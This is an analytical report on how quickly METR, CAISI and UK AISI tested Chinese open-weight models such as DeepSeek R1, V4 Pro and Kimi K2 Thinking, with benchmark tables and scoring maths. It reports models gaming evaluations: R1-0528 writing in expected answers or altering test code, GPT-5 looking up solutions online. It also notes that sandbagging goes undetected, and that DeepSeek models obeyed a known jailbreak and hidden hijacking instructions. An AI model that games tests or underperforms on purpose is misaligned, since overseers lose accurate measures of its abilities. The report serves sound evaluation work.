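METR's third report, published on June 27, covered V3 and R1 again, along with their spring updates, V3-0324 and R1-0528, and the two Qwen models. METR ran each of the six models eight times on each of 131 tasks in software, machine learning, security and general reasoning, for 1,048 runs per model. It added a set of very short software tasks to calculate the time horizons. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting them, and spent roughly one working day per model on elicitation.

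| Model | Time horizon in minutes | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 2.2 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | 2.2 to 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 | 8.8 to 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 23.1 | 11.0 to 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | 13.7 to 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31.2 | 13.0 to 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 13.0 to 58.4 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92.2 | 46.2 to 169.4 |

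METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before R1-0528, had a time horizon about three times as long. This is fairly reassuring about R1-0528's marginal risk, although o3 was a closed model.

The differences among DeepSeek's own models are much less certain. The intervals for R1 and R1-0528 overlap almost entirely. R1-0528 ranks higher when a model has to succeed half the time, but when it has to succeed 80% of the time, R1 can manage tasks of 4.3 minutes and R1-0528 only 3.8. METR's data do not show that the May update made R1 more autonomous.

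The absolute numbers also changed between reports, although DeepSeek had not changed the weights. METR put V3's time horizon at about 30 minutes in February, just under 33 in March and 18.5 in June, while R1's fell from 35 minutes in March to 27 in June. METR spent less time on elicitation in June, which may have lowered the results, but the change of tasks probably mattered more, because the models' relative positions hardly changed. V3 was level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February and again in June, when Sonnet scored 18.2 minutes. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview both times. Time horizons are therefore most useful for comparing models that METR has tested in the same way, and it would be misleading to compare R1's 35 minutes from March with another model's result from June.

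METR warned that better software might bring out much more ability than it had found, and that its tests would not catch a model that deliberately underperformed. It expected most of the models to gain little from a higher limit on reasoning text. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which was hard to run for longer because the hosting was unreliable, so its five-minute result may be an underestimate. METR also checked for cheating, first with another AI model and then by hand, and scored flagged runs as zero. R1-0528 tried to cheat most often, in 15 runs, usually by writing in the expected answers or altering the test code.

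The lags of 40 and 55 weeks for the Qwen models are by far the longest in this group, but they are not good evidence of slow testing, because METR seems to have gone back to these models to trace how quickly Chinese developers had improved. Alibaba had already replaced both with Qwen3 in April 2025. METR's June report did not include Qwen3, so readers could learn little from it about what the then-current Qwen flagship could do.

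### CAISI's report of September 2025

CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the report compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance, and others covered security and political censorship.

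DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office, 36 weeks before the center's report. In his first weeks he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and asked for a new plan within 180 days, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The plan came out in July and directed the center to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the report followed about ten weeks later. The 36-week delay may therefore have had more to do with when the center got its orders than with how long the testing took.

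CAISI tested models' hacking ability with two sets of tasks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Cybench is the set of 40 competition problems that Stanford researchers had used on Llama 3.1. In CVE-Bench, a model has to write an attack on a publicly known vulnerability and prove that it works, for example by creating a particular file on the target server. CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, which mixed public and private tasks. It later reprinted the scores, given as percentages of tasks solved, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

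| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

NIST emphasized that DeepSeek trailed the best American models by about 30 percentage points on each set. But gpt-oss is the more relevant comparison for judging how much danger DeepSeek's releases added, because anyone could download it too. It beat V3.1 on both sets, so by September 2025 a would-be attacker looking for a free model had an American one that was at least as good at these tasks. This comparison does not cover the first half of the year, when gpt-oss did not exist.

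R1-0528, released four months after R1, also solved more than twice the share of Cybench tasks that R1 had. METR had found almost no difference between the two models. CAISI's tasks may have been more sensitive to what changed, or R1-0528 may have handled tools better than R1, which METR had described as having trouble with them. Either way, METR's June report did not show the improvement, and an autonomy score that mixes hacking with other work is a poor substitute for a hacking score.

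Some of the American scores may be slightly too high. CAISI later searched the records of its agent tests for cheating and described the results in NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and none involving a DeepSeek model. On CVE-Bench, several models, including Opus 4, had produced the required effect on the server without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI does not say whether the September scores came from these runs. Even if they did, and each of the three Cybench cases gained GPT-5 a whole task out of 40, its lead over V3.1 would shrink only from 33.5 points to 26. The CVE-Bench scores are more sensitive to cheating, since the records covered only 15 tasks and each was worth almost seven points.

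According to Ticong, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. This avoided the unreliable hosting that had hampered METR, and it meant the scores reflect what an attacker would get from the weights, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its app. NIST notes that CAISI kept parts of the method, including its way of counting text budgets, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following year.

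When CAISI used a widely known jailbreak, the DeepSeek models complied with the great majority of plainly malicious requests, while the American models refused most of them. DeepSeek's models were also much more likely to abandon a user's task and follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on. This weakness mainly endangers people who use the models for their own work.

The Commerce Department presented the results as a contest, with Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the report showed that "American AI dominates." A week later, *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington institute focused on national security, used the same results to argue for stricter export controls. CAISI was more cautious and called the findings preliminary, MeriTalk reported. The scores look sound enough, but ranking models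 by nationality doesn't show how dangerous they are. A model can trail GPT-5 badly and still be the most capable one that a criminal can run without supervision. The ranking was also already becoming outdated. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had released an experimental V3.2 the same week as the report.

CAISI appears not to have measured biological or chemical weapons ability. Neither NIST's summary nor the list of benchmarks in Tom's Hardware includes such a test, and NIST's later table of capability scores covers only hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, and mathematics. The closest benchmark is GPQA, which tests general scientific knowledge with graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

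V3.1's GPQA score of 79.3%, close to Claude Opus 4's 78.8%, was a good reason to look further. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. A similar GPQA score does not mean that V3.1 could give the same help. But V3.1 was free to download and had no comparable safeguards, and its developer had published no assessment of the danger.

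DeepSeek's models are also unlikely to have simply memorized the questions. In February, METR had tested V3, the predecessor of V3.1, on reworded GPQA questions and on 18 unpublished ones. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and somewhat better on the unpublished ones. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but both results count against memorization.

### What outsiders knew about R1 in the meantime

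Autonomy was the best-covered area. Within seven weeks of R1's release, a public evaluation had found it about as capable as o1-preview, and METR's second measurement in June was consistent with this. The main doubt was whether the testing had elicited the full capabilities of the models.

Much less was public about hacking. METR's tasks included some hacking, such as attacks on websites, but METR did not report a separate score for it. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It published only that range, in mid-2026, so it is unclear whether R1 was among the models tested. University researchers may have included R1 in a hacking benchmark before September, as they had with Llama 3.1, so CAISI's 36 weeks is the longest the lag could have been.

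The wait for R1's hacking score did little harm, because R1 turned out to be weak, solving only about one in six of the Cybench tasks. But nobody relying on the government's published tests could have known that in February, and some US agencies had to decide on their own whether to allow DeepSeek. NASA and the Navy told staff not to use it because of national security concerns, according to CSIS. The delay mattered more for R1-0528, which was clearly better at hacking and had been available for almost 18 weeks when CAISI published its results.

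The best-known early evidence on biology was a remark by a competitor. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast ChinaTalk that his company had tested whether a DeepSeek model would provide information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or through a search engine. He said it had done worse than practically any other model Anthropic had tested, because nothing prevented it from producing such information. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this respect, though later ones might be.

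Amodei's statement is weak evidence, because Anthropic did not publish the questions, the scores or the names of the other models, and he did not specify which DeepSeek model it had tested. His complaint was mainly that the model did not refuse, so it concerned safeguards more than ability. He also had an interest in criticizing DeepSeek, because Anthropic competes with it and he was publicly arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The reassuring part of his statement is a little more credible, since it did not help that argument, but outsiders could not check it either. The statement does show that a company with biology tests ready could run them on a DeepSeek model within weeks of R1's release. If Anthropic had published the comparison, it could have been the first serious outside test of DeepSeek in this area.

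In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of gpt-oss that included R1-0528, which was then about ten weeks old. OpenAI was also a competitor, but readers could examine its methods and numbers. The study did not cover the original R1, which had been available to download for more than six months.

Outside testing covered Alibaba's newer models less well than DeepSeek's. OpenAI included a version of Qwen3 in the same study. CAISI's cheating records show that the center had also run Qwen3-235B on both of its sets of hacking tasks and QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model, on Cybench. But in that account NIST describes only how the two models tried to cheat, for example by guessing answers, and does not say how many tasks either solved.

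## Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5, November 2025 to spring 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. METR published a measurement of its autonomy on November 19, after 1.9 weeks, and CAISI published hacking scores on December 12, after 5.1 weeks. Both organizations were faster than they had been with any DeepSeek or Qwen model. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K2.5, came out on January 27, 2026. It was clearly stronger, but METR's public log still had no entry for it in August. CAISI tested K2.5, but the result appeared only as a single combined score in an evaluation of another company's model.

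K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. It alternates between reasoning and using tools such as web search or a programming environment. Moonshot AI reports in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Such long runs matter for hacking and autonomous work, but the announcement includes no results on hazards or safeguards. People could use the model immediately through Moonshot's app and programming interface, and could download it by November 7, so the delay before outside testing is almost the same from either date.

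### METR's measurement of K2 Thinking

Thirteen days from release to publication is close to the minimum for a METR evaluation, which for an open-weight model includes finding a suitable host. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported on November 7 that Baseten, Fireworks, Novita, Parasail and other hosts were just launching their versions, so METR probably relied on a service a few days old.

Hosting matters more for a model like this than for a simple chatbot, because if a host cuts the reasoning short or garbles a tool call, the error affects every later step of a long task. METR had already had trouble with unreliable hosting for Qwen2.5-72B. Such faults nearly always lower a score, so it is safer to read METR's result as a minimum.

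METR published the estimate as a point on its interactive chart, without a full report like those on DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The text of METR's page gives no figure for K2 Thinking and does not identify the host. The result still counts as a serious outside test of autonomy, because METR used its standard tasks and compared the model with its rivals. But the earlier reports described how each model failed and which software METR used to run it, which made it possible to judge how far the scores might rise.

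The estimate may also be hard to compare with later ones. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several reasons for leaving models out, including that a model was far from the frontier when released. If METR left out K2 Thinking, the model's only estimate comes from the older tasks, while models added later in 2026 were measured on the new ones. A comparison between the two sets would be rough but still have some value, since most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty intervals of the old ones.

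### CAISI's scores

CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November. It used the method of its September report on DeepSeek and reprinted the scores of the older models, so it had only one new model to run. That probably explains much of the speed. These are the percentages of tasks solved, as they stand in the version that NIST updated on January 9, 2026:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
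|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on known software flaws | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking competition problems | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science answers | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
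| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

Only the first two rows measure a hazardous ability. CVE-Bench's attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities resemble those criminals use against organizations that are slow to install updates, whereas Cybench's contest problems are more like puzzles. K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 15 percentage points on CVE-Bench and by 33.5 on Cybench.

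gpt-oss is again the better baseline for judging how much danger the release added, because it was already free to download. K2 Thinking scored 8.3 points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and 9.5 points lower on Cybench, so the two models' averages are almost identical. An attacker who already had gpt-oss gained little overall. The possible exception is attacks on known vulnerabilities, where K2 Thinking had the highest score of any downloadable model in CAISI's table. But if CAISI used the same 15 CVE-Bench tasks that its later review of cheating covered, the 8.3-point lead amounts to little more than one task.

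NIST's summary describes K2 Thinking as an improvement on earlier open-weight models but only a modest one on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The table fits that description loosely. K2 Thinking showed no improvement on Cybench, gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, and beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. The summary also compares it with American models that were no longer the newest. GPT-5 dated from August and Opus 4 from May, so the gap to the best closed models in December was probably larger than the table shows.

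The absolute scores are probably too low. Moonshot reported 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, 15 points more than CAISI found. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the center's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that differences in prompts, the software around the model and limits on text are likely causes. The same differences could also lower hacking scores. They affect every model in the table, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves, but a tight limit on text may lower the score of a model built for hundreds of tool calls more than most.

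Developers' own scores also depend on how the test is set up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K2 Thinking scored 51.3% when it could browse Hugging Face, where material from the test may be available. Moonshot AI blocked the site and reported 44.9%. Hacking tests with open web access have the same weakness, as CAISI found when GPT-5 looked up Cybench solutions online.

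CAISI reported no test of biological or chemical weapons ability. K2 Thinking scored five points higher than Claude Opus 4 on GPQA, which was a stronger reason to test for that ability than V3.1's score had been. OpenAI's August 2025 study had included the original Kimi K2, but results for that model are weak evidence about a successor that reasons at length and uses tools.

CAISI also did not repeat the jailbreak and hijacking tests from its DeepSeek report. It did measure censorship, and found that K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. It also found that, a month after each model's release, people had downloaded K2 Thinking from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Low adoption limits how many ordinary users a model's flaws can hurt, but because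 an attacker needs only one copy, it offers much less protection against misuse.

### METR's log after November 2025

After K2 Thinking, METR added time horizons for eight more models by May 8, 2026, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. As of August 2026, METR's log had no later entries. METR also listed some recent models that had no time horizon yet, all American: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

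As of August 2026, METR's log showed no Chinese model after K2 Thinking, so its chart gained none for at least the nine months after that model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports METR's evaluations of public models' ability to speed up AI research. Those models could include Chinese open-weight ones, so the record after August is less clear.

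UK AISI published no score for K2 Thinking or K2.5, though it may well have tested them. Its internal comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking ability covered open-weight models released from January to September 2025. Both Kimi models came out after that period and before AISI's first public comparison, in mid-2026, which gave results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K2.5

K2.5 came out less than 12 weeks after K2 Thinking, again with weights that anyone could download. Artificial Analysis judged it the new leading open-weight model, behind only the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the commentator Zvi in *Kimi K2.5*. He lists scores of 77% on SWE-Bench, about six points above Moonshot's figure for K2 Thinking, and 88% on the hardest part of GPQA, where the best closed model scored 92%. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published on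 February 2, presents the model as part of a shift toward AI that plans complex work and takes long series of actions. By the standard used here, K2.5 clearly belongs on the list of releases that outsiders should have tested.

CAISI tested K2.5. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro combined results from hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics into one ability score per model. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports that V4 Pro scored about 200 points above K2.5, the previous best Chinese model. V4 Pro did not exist before April, so this result came at least nine weeks after K2.5's release. Moonshot released K2.6 the same month.

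The scale needs some care. Digital Today takes a 200-point lead to mean that a model is three times as likely to solve a task, but CAISI's scale concerns odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by about

10^(*d*/400)

which is roughly 3 for 200 points and exactly 10 for 400. On a task that K2.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1, V4 Pro's are about 3, and V4 Pro succeeds about 75% of the time. On a task that K2.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro's rate is about 96%. Only on tasks that K2.5 almost never solves does the success rate itself come close to tripling.

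So K2.5 was well behind V4 Pro, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier. This is mildly reassuring about K2.5's general ability. But the combined score is too coarse to count as a serious outside test of hacking, because it mixes hacking with mathematics and science, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons. There does not appear to be a separate CAISI report on K2.5.

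At least one research paper deals specifically with K2.5's safety, so the model should not be recorded as untested. Its lag should stay blank until someone has checked whether the paper amounts to a serious outside test. However, the two organizations that covered K2 Thinking within six weeks published nothing comparable on K2.5, its stronger successor.

### What a small team can test

Universities and independent researchers can do much of the same testing as governments, which makes a shortage of government results matter less. Cybench is public, as are two harder test sets that CAISI adopted later: CTF-Archive, with 285 competition problems, and ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Inspect, which UK AISI built for running evaluations, is open-source software that both METR and CAISI use. A few outside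 researchers could have seriously tested the hacking ability of K2.5 and several rivals with any of the tests available at the time.

Computing costs would not have stopped outside testers. AISI estimates that one run on its simulated corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so the ten runs behind each average would cost about $460 and $12. The network itself is the expensive part. Experts had to design and build it, and outsiders can't download it. Private tasks have the further advantage that a developer can't have trained on them, even by accident.

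Government institutes also have more control over how they run a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as it had the DeepSeek models, and first checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. A small team can do the same check, but K2 Thinking's weights take up 594 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor can hold, so most small teams would have to rent a hosted version and accept its faults.

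Teams that can use only the public versions of closed models face a less obvious handicap when they compare them with open-weight models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it compared it with versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that had their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse some hacking or biology tasks that the models are able to do. If a team scores those refusals as failures, the open-weight model will look closer to the frontier than it is, and its release will seem to add more danger than it does.

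Small teams can test a model on many topics quickly. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a one-person study of a later Moonshot model, examined refusals, honesty, persuasion, misaligned behavior and dual-use knowledge, with three other models as controls. But its two set-ups differed in host, use of reasoning and presence of a filter, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of these. The American and British institutes' joint test of the same model, described by NIST, covered fewer topics but examined hacking in more depth.

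In some areas, a small team with enough computing power could have gone further than the government did. It could have retrained a model to stop refusing, whereas CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed. It could also have used the published question sets on virology and laboratory work, which were available throughout this period. As of July 2026, CAISI's biology test graded whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

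## Four Chinese releases in April 2026

Between April 7 and April 24, 2026, four Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models: Z.ai's GLM-5.1, MiniMax's M2.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and published its report on May 1, one week after the release. Brief searches found no serious outside test of the other three, but they were not thorough enough to establish that none exists. The four models had similar general ability and release dates, so neither benchmark scores nor timing can explain much of the difference in attention.

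### Release dates

The 18-day window covers only the release of weights. MiniMax (2026) made M2.7 available through its app and API on March 18, more than three weeks before anyone could download the weights. Sources differ by a day on when the weights were released. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives April 11, and Çelebi's *MiniMax M2.7 matches GPT-5.3-Codex in software engineering tasks* (2026) gives April 12.

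The other three models first became available on the same day their weights were released. Z.ai's release notes, *New Released* (2026), date GLM-5.1 to April 7, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.1*, found the weights on Hugging Face that day. DeepSeek (2026) announced on April 24 that V4 was live and open-sourced. Moonshot AI's announcement of K2.6, *Kimi K2.6*, gives no date. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) puts the release on April 20, while Lv (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities*, puts it on April 21. The time difference between New York and Beijing probably explains the discrepancy.

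| Model | First access | Weight release | Weeks in use by May 1 | Serious outside test by May 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | March 18 | April 11 or 12 | 6.3 | None found |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | April 7 | 3.4 | None found |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 or 21 | April 20 or 21 | 1.4 to 1.6 | None found |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | April 24 | 1.0 | CAISI, hacking only |

The one model with a published test was therefore the one that outsiders had had for the shortest time.

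### How alike the models were

At its release, GLM-5.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, more than any other open-weight model. The best closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. K2.6 and V4 Pro soon followed, and all three open-weight models scored three to six points below the top.

People who compared the models' work without knowing which model produced it saw little difference either. On April 26, the ranking site Arena rated GLM-5.1 at 1,534 for web development and K2.6 at 1,529. A five-point lead on that scale means people would prefer GLM-5.1's work about 51% of the time.

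M2.7 is harder to rank. MiniMax reported that it scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, while Moonshot reported 58.6% for K2.6 and Z.ai reported 58.4% for GLM-5.1. Each company ran its own model, so a difference of about two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The models differed more in size. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, K2.6 has 1.1 trillion and GLM-5.1 has 754 billion, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). But V4 Pro's files are smaller than GLM-5.1's, at 865 gigabytes compared with 1.51 terabytes, so V4 Pro was not obviously harder to run. An institute with its own servers could have hosted either.

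### How CAISI puts nine benchmarks on one scale

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It hosted the model on rented servers, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, except in the PortBench row, where tasks can earn partial credit, and the last row, which gives a combined score.

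| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
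| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| All five | Combined score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI adapted item response theory rather than taking a plain average of these percentages. An average would be hard to interpret, because 90% on an easy test is a smaller achievement than 50% on a hard one. Examiners use item response theory to work out students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

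Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

METR uses the same kind of S-shaped curve for time horizons, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, while CAISI infers difficulty from which models succeed.

CAISI starts with a grid of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task, and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the grid. A task that almost every model solves gets a low δ, while a model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high θ. The grid behind V4 Pro's score covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some that V4 Pro did not take. Models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as the tasks they attempt overlap enough, so CAISI can put V4 Pro on the same chart as older models that took older tests.

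The combined score is θ in different units. In this statistical model, the odds of success are exp(θ − δ). When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. Since a 400-point difference on CAISI's scale corresponds to ten times the odds, one unit of θ is about 174 points.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is

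10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task are therefore about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. Both scores have an uncertainty of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the ratio probably lies between 11 and 18. What that means in practice depends on the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4 Pro's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
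| 99% | 88% |

The benchmark scores show a smaller gap than the fourteenfold ratio, partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On the hacking test, for example, scores of 71% and 32% amount to only about a fivefold difference in odds. If both models solved nearly all of the easiest third of a test and almost none of the hardest third, while GPT-5.5 solved 90% of the middle third and V4 Pro solved 39%, their totals would be about 63% and 46%. The odds based on those totals would differ only twofold, even though the odds on each task in the middle third differ fourteenfold.

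CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, which gives each task one number, and says this version predicts results well. More elaborate versions, described in an EBSCO overview of the method, also account for how sharply a task separates strong from weak candidates and how often weak ones get it right anyway. Both refinements keep the more important assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability in everything from hacking to mathematics. The results only partly support that assumption, since V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solves far fewer of the hacking problems.

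### The hacking score

Only one of the nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, measures a hazardous ability. Its 285 problems come from hacking competitions. Because CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, hacking makes up one-fifth of the combined score. The science tests include biology and chemistry questions, but none about weapons. The test of porting software between programming languages is at best a partial measure of autonomy. The report also has no results on safeguards or resistance to hijacking, both of which CAISI had tested in DeepSeek's models the previous September.

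Even the 32% on the hacking test is partly an estimate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on some of the problems and used the statistical model to fill in the rest. It does not describe the calculation, but the usual method is to estimate θ from the problems the model did attempt and then add up its predicted chances on the others:

estimated score = (problems solved + sum of σ(θ − δ) over untried problems) / 285

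This is a sensible way to save time, and CAISI may have needed it because it published so soon after the release, but the result can mislead. CAISI does not say how many problems V4 Pro attempted, or whether it estimated θ from the hacking problems alone. If θ came from all five domains, V4 Pro's strength in mathematics would have raised its estimated hacking score. This kind of estimate also can't show whether a model solves a few problems far harder than its overall ability suggests, and finding such unexpected abilities is one of the main reasons to test for hazards.

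Two months later, CAISI reprinted the same partial estimate in its report on GLM-5.2. The report gave no V4 Pro score for ExploitBench, the more realistic of its two hacking tests.

CAISI's set-up probably understated what a determined attacker could do. It used Inspect's standard agent program and limited each hacking attempt to a million "weighted tokens," a measure of how much text the model processes. METR had found in 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 did much better with a more elaborate program, and V4 Pro is cheap enough, at $3.48 for a million tokens of output, that an attacker could let it process more text than CAISI did. On the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive. A low price also lets an attacker try more often, though CAISI presents the cost comparison as a matter of commercial competition.

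It is hard to judge what V4 Pro added to the tools attackers could already download, because none of the three comparison models is open-weight and the report gives no hacking score for Kimi K2.5. The most useful comparison is with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that also scored 32%. A hacker with access to V4 Pro had a model about as capable as a cheap American one, with no company monitoring its use.

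The report still counts as a serious outside test of hacking, so V4 Pro's lag in that area is 1.0 week, much shorter than for any earlier DeepSeek model. UK AISI tested V4 Pro's hacking ability in more depth that summer.

### The eight-month estimate

CAISI placed V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier because GPT-5, the American model it most resembled, was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of about two months.

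The choice of benchmarks explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on six of CAISI's nine tests. It was ahead on four, one point behind on GPQA and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified. On the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it was 14 to 17 points behind. Those three tests make up half of the combined score. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 carry a fifth each because they are the only benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning, and PortBench carries a tenth. One of the three results is partly an estimate. Without those three tests, V4 Pro would look nearly as good as a model then about two months old, as DeepSeek maintained.

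Leaving out the three disputed tests would be a mistake, though. Three of the other six are mathematics tests on which all four models scored at least 90%, so they barely distinguish the models. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. Two of the disputed tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so developers have little opportunity to train on them. That can't explain the result on the third, the hacking test CTF-Archive, because it is public.

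A gap of eight months is more believable than one of two, but CAISI's error bars understate the uncertainty. American models gained about 200 points between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.6 in February, or roughly 33 a month, so V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points amounts to less than a month. A different but equally defensible choice of weights could move the estimate by much more than that. For misuse, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in overall ability, and AISI later estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months for leading open-weight models.

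### GLM-5.1, M2.7 and Kimi K2.6

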